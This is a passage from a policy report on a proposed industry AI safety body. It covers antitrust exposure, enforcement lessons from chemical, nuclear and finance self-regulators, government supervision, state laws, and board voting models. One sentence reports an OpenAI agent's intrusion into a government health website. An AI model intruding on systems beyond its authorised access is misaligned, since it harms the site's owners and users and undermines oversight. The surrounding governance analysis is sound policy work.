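In 2004 Congress extended the protection to standards bodies. A body qualifies only if its procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Affected parties must hear about the work and be able to take part, and no single group may dominate it. For safety standards, US standards bodies often cap any one interest at one-third of the membership. The protection covers the body but not the companies taking part. SAFA could therefore qualify while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic remained exposed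 for what they did through it, unless their work also counted as joint research.

A lawsuit over antivirus testing shows how a body's membership can lack balance. NSS Labs, which tests security products, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2018. Most of AMTSO's members were vendors of those products, and NSS alleged that they had outvoted the testers to pass a testing standard that amounted to a boycott. AMTSO invoked the 2004 protection.

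The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) argued that AMTSO should have to prove its procedures were balanced, not just assert it. It also pointed out that a 70% voting requirement means little when one group has nearly all the votes. According to Baron and Larouche (2019), the court dismissed the claims that August, before any trial could establish whether AMTSO was balanced. The department's filing therefore sets no precedent. In *Ruling dismisses antitrust claims against AMTSO*, the law firm Schwabe found little evidence that the 2004 law had limited anyone's liability as Congress intended.

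SAFA's plan closely resembles AMTSO, since companies that need testing would certify the testers. To get the 2004 protection, SAFA's founders will need to give evaluators, smaller developers and others real influence over the standards before anyone sues.

### From a shared test to a shared slowdown

Sharing a test method carries the least antitrust risk. It fits the 1984 Act's description of joint research, and each company remains free to decide what to do with the results. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only released ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the tests. The risk rises when companies use a shared method to shut out a rival or an evaluator, which is what NSS alleged.

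An incident report is nearly as safe if it covers only what went wrong and how to fix it. The Justice Department and the FTC stated in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents that statement as a model for AI. Congress went further in 2015 and exempted the exchange of cyber threat indicators from competition law. A report about an unreleased model needs more care because it can show rivals what a company plans to sell and when. The companies could remove launch dates, costs and customers' names before sending it.

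A shared release delay comes much closer to breaking competition law, and its wording could matter a great deal. If a standard requires thirty days of outside testing, each developer still chooses when to start and can compete to be ready first. If the companies agree that nobody will release a model before March, they have fixed the date themselves, and a court could treat that as a plain limit on output. Even the thirty-day rule would need a good explanation of why the tests take that long.

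Agreements to slow training carry the most risk under competition law. Researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a danger test pauses work and notifies the others, who then pause work on similar models. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this version easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's product. He points out that the commitments, notification, checks and penalties that make a pause work are also the evidence that competitors made an agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that companies fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. That would be lawful more often, but companies would have no assurance that their rivals would slow down too.

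EU law can apply to looser coordination, because Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports the European Commission's position, in the context of pricing software, that exchanging information can break the law even without a formal agreement. Developers that shared launch plans through SAFA might therefore break EU law without agreeing to delay a launch. Regulation 2023/1066 exempts some joint research, partly because partners with complementary skills can make faster progress (Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). The exemption does not generally cover agreements that limit output.

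### Do safety bodies entrench incumbents?

The "cartel" charge from Cohere's Aidan Gomez is partly about membership. According to CNA, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. Anthropic has promised to have permanent outside evaluators and wants governments to hold its competitors to the same promise. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this a classic way of raising rivals' costs. It borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's image of "Bootleggers and Baptists", who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists for moral reasons.

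Established companies have used safety standards this way. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited people to join a standards association and vote to exclude plastic conduit from the national electrical code. They won by four votes. Although the association had followed its own voting rules, the Supreme Court refused in 1988 to shield the steel companies from a competition claim.

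Amodei answers that rules can exempt small companies and burden the leaders most. This deals well with cost, at least for companies well below the threshold. It helps less with a developer just under the threshold, or with one that gives its model away and has no sales to pay for testing. It also does not address Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. SAFA has not published a standard, so nobody can yet show that it has excluded anyone. Its founders could weaken the charge by giving outside companies votes on the standards and letting someone else set the threshold.

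### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic and OpenAI are largely talking about different kinds of cooperation when they appear to disagree about whether they need a waiver from competition law. Amodei wants the waiver for joint limits on pace, though a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight also mentions government mediation. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane replied that the three companies need no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today. Lehane is probably right about shared tests and properly run standards work, and Amodei is right that a joint limit on training raises a separate legal question.

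Reports also differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the AI industry is seeking. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's proposal as narrow. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Federal officials have been open to cooperation but unenthusiastic about an exemption. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but had to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September Stanley Woodward was running the division, and he said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson,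 said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq.

Guidance is the more likely result. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Companies can also ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department responds to a specific plan before they carry it out. In November the Chamber, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which contains anonymous answers from competition experts. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. One said industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

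Guidance does not bind states or private plaintiffs, some of whom have already sued. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI down. The complaint is built from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Praising the same essay is weak evidence of a deal, since each company could have decided to slow down on its own. A signed promise to train more slowly would be much stronger evidence.

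Presidential action or legislation could remove more of this risk than guidance can. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution because if Congress required developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with rivals.

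## Enforcement and government supervision

Even a lawful, well-written safety standard fails if members ignore it. Testing takes time, so a developer that secretly skips a test can release its model before rivals that ran it. A company that thinks only of money will obey when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it would gain by cheating. Suppose an early release is worth $200 million and the chance of discovery is one in four. The penalty would then have to exceed $800 million, far more than an industry body is likely to collect from a member. A shared body therefore needs good inspectors or the backing of a more powerful authority.

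### What a private body can do to a member

Expulsion is an effective penalty only if membership is valuable. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, because federal law requires nearly all such firms to belong. A developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models. The other members would lose its warnings about jailbreaks and incidents, which gives them a reason not to expel it.

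Publicity is an easier way to enforce standards. A body could announce that a model had failed its tests, which would make some customers hesitate to buy it. The effect would depend partly on who made the announcement. 李 lists candidates for SAFA's top posts including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, though the group had not approached everyone on the list. A company would find it hard to ignore a rebuke from either of them. But if the members control the board, they also decide whether to publicize the failure.

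Members could also sign a contract that sets a payment for each breach. American courts enforce such a payment if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but usually not if it is only a punishment. The loss from a skipped test that hurt no one is hard to estimate.

Insurers and large customers can put pressure on developers in ways that the shared body cannot. An insurer can charge more, or refuse cover, when a developer fails an inspection. Thomas suggests that the US government buy AI only from developers that meet a shared body's standards, once CAISI has approved them. The executive branch could do this without a new law. This would strongly influence a company that wants defence contracts but have little effect on one that earns its revenue from advertising.

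### Chemical plants, reactors and the power grid

The best-known test of self-regulation without penalties comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, and a few years later the American chemical makers' trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For the first decade, companies reported their own progress, and the association expelled no one for falling short.

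In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme's results using federal data on toxic releases from about 3,600 plants, belonging to some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and by some of their estimates members improved more slowly.

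Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which follows plants up to 2001. Their result was worse for the programme, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership made an accident about 69% less likely.

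The two findings may well be consistent. An explosion makes the news, costs the owner a lot of money and damages the whole industry, so companies already want to prevent it and can use one another's advice. Fewer people notice routine emissions, and cutting them costs money. If AI developers behave the same way, a body without penalties could help prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack but fail to get developers to run slow, expensive tests that outsiders would not notice were missing.

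The threat of expulsion seems to affect which companies join an industry programme. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' environmental programmes. They found signs that dirtier companies joined to benefit from the programmes' good name, and that a credible threat of expulsion could prevent this. The sample was small, and the programmes differed in more than their penalties.

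Nuclear power is the standard example of self-regulation that works. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every commercial operator in the country belongs. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant watching people work, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The grades are not public, but the industry's chief executives see them at a closed meeting, where each learns whose plant was graded lowest. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

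The operators also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a reactor. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, describes the commission's closure of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years to little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. The owner's directors acted only after the closure. INPO's president told them that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and its two top executives soon left.

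American reactors ran at less than 60% of their capacity around 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to tell how much, because there are no non-members for comparison and the commission tightened its own rules over the same years.

For decades the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) relied on voluntary standards for the power grid. In August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people, and American and Canadian investigators found that companies at the centre of it had broken several of these standards. Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005, and the first ones became enforceable in 2007.

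SAFA would start out much closer to Responsible Care than to INPO, because Meta expects to stay outside, no common insurer reads the test results, and no regulator is ready to shut down a developer that ignores them. Its founders do share a reputation, though, as the nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. They could copy INPO's peer inspections and closed meeting immediately, which would at least make cheating harder to hide from rivals.

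### How a supervised SRO makes and enforces a rule

Thomas has set out the most detailed design for an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) supervised by a regulator. If the SRO wants developers to test a model's hacking ability before their own employees start using the model, its technical staff draft the rule with help from engineers on loan from the companies. The board approves or rejects the draft but does not write rules itself. An approved draft then goes to the regulator and is not binding until the regulator agrees.

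FINRA files its proposed rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the text and invites comments. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide and can extend that to 90, or to 240 if it opens formal proceedings. If a shared AI safety body's rules took 240 days to approve, a developer could release one or two new models before a rule written for its previous model took effect.

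A supervisor can also ask for a rule that the industry would prefer not to write. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which supervises NERC, can order it to propose a standard on a particular matter, but according to Thomas it can do nothing about a weak response. The SEC can add to an SRO's rules or delete parts of them. Thomas would combine the two powers, so that the supervisor names a subject and a deadline, then writes the rule itself if the SRO fails to respond properly. Without that threat, he expects an SRO to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop.

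Suppose a developer breaks the hacking rule by letting its engineers use a new model for two weeks before testing it. Enforcement staff, who are separate from the people who design the tests, find this during an examination. They first try to agree with the company on a remedy, such as extra tests on the next model. If the company disputes the finding and the talks fail, the case goes to a formal hearing. The company can appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

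The SRO would impose the lighter sanctions, such as additional testing or closer monitoring. The supervisor would handle major violations, for which it might impose a large fine or suspend a model already on the market. It could also punish an SRO that failed to enforce its own rules. Thomas adds that the developers' safety officers, who sign off on evaluations, could need a licence from the SRO and would risk losing it if they signed a false result.

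Thomas also expects members to want enforcement, because each rule burdens some companies more than others, and those it burdens least will want their rivals held to it. That is plausible for a test that one company has already built and another has not, but much less plausible for a rule that burdens all of them heavily.

### Why American courts require government approval

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Courts have concluded that Congress may not hand that power to private parties unless a government body keeps control, which is known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In 1936, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives fix wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a replacement under which industry boards proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject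 or change them.

How much control the government must have over a private regulator is still in dispute, and the main test case is horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety rules for the sport, subject to approval by the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court found this unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission could reject a rule but not change it. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change rules. In 2024 the same court accepted the new rulemaking arrangement but ruled against the authority's enforcement powers, because it could investigate and punish people without enough government control. Two other appeals courts had upheld the enforcement powers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back for reconsideration.

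Expulsion raises the same problem. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI statute would therefore be safest if the supervisor could edit the SRO's rules, review its serious penalties before they take effect, and enforce the rules itself.

SAFA's founders can still bind themselves by contract, because a contract does not exercise government power. But it cannot bind Meta or anyone else who declines to sign. A law that made every future SAFA standard compulsory before lawmakers had seen it would be open to the objection that succeeded in 1936.

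### What governments had done by December 2026

The White House accord has the right signatories but no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. The accord commits the six signatories to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories also acknowledge in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The signatories could use their meetings to adopt SAFA's standards, extending them to Meta and xAI, but only if Zuckerberg dropped his objection to industry-wide coordination.

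State laws offer firmer support, though most of it is indirect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they have incorporated "industry-consensus best practices" (Governor of California, 2025). *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's report on the law (Ziosi, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while public bodies check their claims. If SAFA published a standard, a developer could hardly leave it out of its framework without some explanation, but the developer could still explain that it had decided not to follow the standard.

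In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that from 2028 these large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. They must publish the results in summarised and redacted form and share them with the state.

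A shared body could make those audits more rigorous. The auditor checks whether a company has kept to the safety framework it wrote itself, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports a related objection from TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications. SAFA plans to supply both. If a developer wrote SAFA's standard into its framework, the auditor could test the company against definite requirements.

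The law would then punish some breaches of that standard. From January 2027, Illinois forbids material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A developer that promised to follow SAFA's tests, skipped them and claimed to have run them would therefore face legal trouble as well as embarrassment.

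The fines are small, though. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. For a company just over the $500 million threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. It is about 0.0002% of Anthropic's $1.3 trillion valuation when it went public in November. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models.

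California may soon ask for much more. In November, an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors and order an emergency shutdown. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, before a court ruled on any challenge from the developer (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). This would avoid the long wait in Thomas's chain of appeals, but it would sometimes stop a model that turns out to be safe.

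These recommendations need legislation. If California adopts them, SAFA could lose part of its purpose there, because the state would write the baseline and license the auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state's standards would refer to national and international ones, so SAFA might still provide much of their content.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would back a standard with large fines. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) says the July version sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could cost about $30 million. The bill relies on government-licensed verification organisations. It gives no special role to an industry body, but the verification organisations could use such a body's tests. LegiScan's *FRONTIER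 Act* listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September, and Trahan released a revised version in November.

Australia announced a regulator on November 10, the same day it published a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier companies operating in the country: maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation, reporting incidents rapidly, publishing their safety frameworks and adapting as standards change. The government promises "significant penalties" but has not said how large they would be, which companies the duties would cover or what an evaluation must include. If a regulator accepted SAFA's tests as independent evaluation, companies would have more reason to pass them. But a regulator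 might reasonably refuse to accept the tests as long as the companies being tested run SAFA.

The Paris call for AI safety and security reaches more countries but has no enforcement mechanism so far. According to BetaKit, six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies have signed it. The companies promise to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also agree to develop and follow common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did Cohere, whose chief executive has called the big labs a cartel. Google and the US government did not sign, so SAFA's founders are divided on the call.

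Of these measures, the Illinois law gives a shared body the most definite support, because it is already enacted and its auditors will need a standard to audit against. California's framework requirement gives similar but weaker support, and all stronger measures are still proposals.

### The case against a supervisor

Government supervision brings political control. Thomas writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so moving supervision from one agency to another no longer protects it from the White House. In September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A supervisor who shared that view could reject every serious rule. Sudden government intervention is just as real a danger, as the overnight freeze on Anthropic's models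 in June showed.

Thomas would place independence in the SRO's board, whose members the president could not dismiss, and restrict the supervisor. The supervisor could edit rules only on listed subjects, would have to give reasons, and could be challenged in court. Those limits would do a good deal to stop it from imposing bad rules, but less to stop it from rejecting good ones for a plausible reason. An earlier version of the plan from the federal bill's sponsors offered a partial remedy by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard too, so that Washington would not be a "single point of failure" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI framework FAQ* (2026)).

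No existing agency fits the job well either. The SEC knows how to supervise an SRO but cannot judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. CAISI has the technical knowledge, but it is part of a department that exists partly to promote industry, and it has never regulated anyone. Thomas would still build the supervisor around CAISI, because a new agency could take years to set up.

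Passing a law also takes time. NERC's standards became enforceable almost four years after the blackout, and AI companies may not have that long. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider federal legislation possible but unlikely within a few months, and they would not rely on a White House they call "capricious". They put more hope in the states. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said that in January he will start working with the legislature on the November recommendations.

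These are good reasons to start a shared body before it has a supervisor, but weaker reasons to leave it without one permanently, because a body with no government behind it has to rely on its members' goodwill when a rule is most against their interests. Thomas's procurement condition would be an intermediate arrangement that could begin without Congress, but a president could also end it alone.

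## Board seats and voting rules

Thomas relies on the board to keep an AI self-regulatory organisation independent, so its independence depends largely on who sits on the board and how many votes a decision needs. The usual proposal, which Hassabis shares, is that independent governors should hold a majority of the seats. This stops the companies from passing anything on their own, but it doesn't guarantee that the independent governors can, and at FINRA, which both men use as their model, they currently can't.

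### FINRA's board

Outsiders first joined the boards of American financial self-regulators during the Great Depression, when the New York Stock Exchange added three public members to a board of thirty. FINRA's predecessor accepted a non-industry majority in the 1990s, after academics found that its members had colluded to widen the gap between buying and selling prices. In *FINRA Governance Review*, Stoltmann and Edwards recount this history and argue that the public seats have not served their purpose. Stoltmann was then president of a bar association for lawyers who represent investors.

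By August 2026, FINRA listed 11 public governors (its term for independent governors), 10 industry governors and its chief executive, Robert Cook, who also has a vote. Public governors hold half of the 22 seats. When everyone attends, a majority is 12, so they need the vote of Cook or an industry governor to pass anything. Thomas gives the current board as 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, the same figures FINRA published early in 2026.

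FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires only that public governors outnumber industry governors on a board of 16 to 25. Industry seats stay at ten, but the number of public seats varies and was 13 as recently as 2024.

Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from mid-size firms and three from large ones. This split prevents either the large firms or the small ones, which far outnumber them, from taking every seat. FINRA (2026) counted 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones in April. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from its nominating committee's list. That committee must have at least as many public governors as industry governors. Stoltmann and Edwards point out that it can therefore be evenly split, and one public governor who leans towards the industry would then give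 the industry control of the list.

Attendance can also determine which group has a majority. Under FINRA's *Meetings of Board; Quorum; Required Vote*, a meeting is valid if a majority of the board attends, including at least half of the public governors. With 11 public governors, at least six must be present. If only six attend and all ten industry governors do, the industry governors have a majority of those present and can pass a proposal without any public votes. Governors can attend by phone or video, but FINRA doesn't allow proxies, so absent governors can't vote.

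The chair, Scott Curtis, is also an industry governor. He is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James and has chaired the board since February 2025, and FINRA announced in July that the board had re-elected him. The by-laws give the chair little power beyond running meetings, but he and the chief executive can each put items on the agenda. At FINRA's regulatory subsidiary, by contrast, the chair and chief executive sit on the board without a vote, according to FINRA's *Qualifications*. If the chief executive had no vote on the main board, the public governors would have a majority, with 11 of 21 votes.

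Public governors hold a majority on FINRA's board, but critics still doubt that FINRA is strict. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. A consultancy that works for securities lawyers found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though by the consultancy's analysis at least 13 qualified. Both complaints are about enforcement, which the staff handle from day to day, so they are only indirect evidence about the board. The public governors could still have pressed for stricter enforcement, and Stoltmann and Edwards think they didn't because many had spent long careers in the industry.

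### Thomas's design for an AI board

The Frontier Model Forum gives each member company a seat. Thomas proposes that the members of an AI body instead elect a smaller number of industry governors. A governor who needs votes from several companies is less likely to push a rule that helps only one of them. Elections also keep the board to a workable size. If all six members of the Forum had a seat and independents had to outnumber them by three, the board would have 15 governors, and each new member would add two more. Thomas accepts that founders may insist on a seat each at the start, and proposes that the law require elections once membership passes a set number.

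Elections work less well with a handful of voters than with the thousands FINRA has. If six developers filled three seats by separate majority votes, any four of them could agree on a slate and win all three seats. Dividing voters into classes by firm size, as FINRA does, or letting each developer vote for only one candidate would prevent some of this.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor could veto a new governor, but appointments would not need its confirmation. With five independent governors on five-year terms, one seat comes up each year, and a hostile administration could still veto candidates for four of the five during a single presidential term. Ten-year terms would cut that to two.

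Hassabis wants a board of famous scientists, but Thomas prefers people more like activist investors. Because the governors would not write the rules themselves, Thomas looks for judgement, political skill and a willingness to confront managers.

The most unusual part is how independents get their seats. A nominating committee with an independent majority would send a candidate to the full board, where the candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independents. Thomas argues that companies will take criticism more seriously from someone they helped choose, while the independents can keep out anyone too friendly to the companies. Since there would be no sitting independents to approve the first ones, the law would name them or set up a selection committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics.

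### How often a bloc gets its way

A simple model shows how much power independent governors gain from a majority of one or two seats. Suppose a nine-seat board has five independent governors and four industry governors, so five votes make a majority. The industry governors always vote together, while each independent governor supports a given proposal with probability *p*, deciding separately from the others.

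On a board with four company members and five independents, the companies need one independent vote to pass a proposal that suits them, such as more time to report an incident. If each independent decides separately and has a 20% chance of agreeing, all five refuse with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The proposal therefore passes about 67% of the time, even though each independent would usually reject it.

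A strict safety rule that the industry opposes, such as a month of outside testing before release, needs the votes of all five independents. If each has an 80% chance of supporting it, it passes only 33% of the time. On a board of 12 independents and 10 industry governors, the same rule needs all 12 independents and passes 7% of the time, even though nearly ten of them would support it on average.

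In general, let *k* be the number of independents, *m* the number of industry governors and *t* the number of votes needed to pass. Under simple majority, *t* is the smallest whole number greater than (*k* + *m*)/2. A proposal that the industry backs needs *r* = *t* − *m* independents, and one that it opposes needs *r* = *t*. The chance of passing is the sum, for *i* from *r* to *k*, of

C(*k*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

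where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* governors out of *k*. If *r* is larger than *k*, the proposal can't pass at all.

| Independent and industry seats | Votes needed | Industry proposal passes (*p* = 0.2) | Strict rule passes (*p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 34% | 26% |
| 7 and 4 | 6 | 42% | 58% |
| 6 and 3 | 5 | 34% | 66% |
| 12 and 10 | 12 | 73% | 7% |
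| 13 and 10 | 12 | 77% | 23% |

Giving independent governors a lead of three seats over industry governors is much more effective than giving them a lead of two, though Thomas treats the two leads as much the same. With four industry governors, increasing the lead from two to three raises the chance of passing a strict rule from 26% to 58%. A lead of two is slightly worse for such a rule than a lead of one, because it makes the total number of seats even and a tied proposal fails. With a lead of three, the independents can still win if one of them votes with industry.

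A three-seat lead also helps independents less on a bigger board. Seven independents against four industry members can meet the strict rule 58% of the time, but 13 against 10 can do so only 23% of the time, because both groups can lose only one vote and the larger group has more people who might vote no. Under strict rules, cutting industry seats would therefore help more than adding seats on both sides.

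FINRA's chief executive has more influence in this model than a single vote would normally give him. The strict rule passes 27% of the time when the board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and a chief executive who backs the rule. With 11 public governors instead of 12, it passes 9% of the time. If the chief executive opposes the rule, the 11 public governors can't pass it even when they all agree.

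### What happens when governors talk or break ranks

The model greatly simplifies how a real board works by assuming that everyone attends, nobody trades votes, and every independent governor is equally likely to agree. The probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are illustrative, since no one has measured how an AI board's governors would vote.

The results depend most on the assumption that independents decide separately. If the five meet beforehand and always vote as a group, and the group is as likely to agree as each member was, the strict rule passes 80% of the time instead of 33%, and the industry's proposal passes 20% instead of 67%. If they vote together on half of all proposals and separately on the rest, the figures are 56% and 44%. Regular meetings without the industry governors could therefore do more for strict rules than an extra seat, though they could also lead the independents to all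 make the same mistake.

Independents also talk to industry governors, who know more about the models and have staff to prepare their arguments. On the board of nine, the companies need to persuade only one independent, and they can choose whichever seems easiest to persuade. That would make the true figure for the industry's proposal higher than 67%.

Companies don't always vote the same way. If one of the four industry governors supports the strict rule, the rule needs votes from only four of the five independents, and its chance of passing rises from 33% to 74%. This could easily happen with AI, because a developer that already runs a test loses nothing when the board requires it of everyone, and the companies planning SAFA disagree with Meta about whether common standards should exist. So an industry governor from a company with unusually strict practices may help the independents more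 than another independent would.

### Changing the number of votes needed

A board can also change its voting rules without changing its seats. One option is a double majority, where a proposal needs a majority of the independents and a majority of the industry governors. Another is to let the independents adopt safety rules alone. The figures below are for the same board of five independents and four industry governors.

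| Rule | Industry proposal passes (*p* = 0.2) | Strict rule that industry opposes passes (*p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all nine | 67% | 33% |
| Two-thirds of all nine | 26% | 0% |
| Double majority | 6% | 0% |
| Majority of the independents alone | 6% | 94% |

The double majority cuts the industry's success rate from 67% to 6% because its proposal needs votes from three independents instead of one. But it also lets the industry governors block any rule they all oppose. Requiring two-thirds of the whole board has the same drawback and gives less protection.

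A double majority works well when the danger is that someone will change a good arrangement, such as by loosening an existing test or removing the head of enforcement. It works badly when the body has no rules yet, because a veto can then block the first ones. A new AI body would be in that position for its first few years.

Thomas's two-sided approval of candidates applies a double majority to appointments, and it could have a similar effect more slowly. The industry governors would only need to hold out for milder candidates. If that lowered each independent's chance of backing a strict rule from 80% to 70%, the chance of the board of nine passing the rule would fall from 33% to 17%. A governor who wants a second term would need the industry's approval again, which is a good reason to give her a single long, non-renewable term.

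The board could also deadlock if the industry governors reject every candidate for a vacant independent seat. That would leave four governors on each side, and because a majority would still take five votes, the independents could no longer pass anything alone. FINRA's elected governors stay in office until a successor qualifies, and an AI body could adopt the same rule for its independents.

### Browsers and the companies that issue certificates

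The CA/Browser Forum has used a double majority for years to set internet security rules. When someone opens a secure website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's address to its encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers their software will trust. The two groups write the common requirements together in the Forum.

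Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a proposal needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by certificate issuers and more than half of those cast by browser makers. Abstentions count only towards the minimum turnout. Each company gets one vote and its affiliates get none. A company that both issues certificates and makes a browser must choose which group to vote in. Members vote on a public mailing list. Issuers far outnumber browser makers, so a single count would let them outvote the browser makers. A separate vote for testers would have answered the similar complaint against AMTSO, the antivirus standards body.

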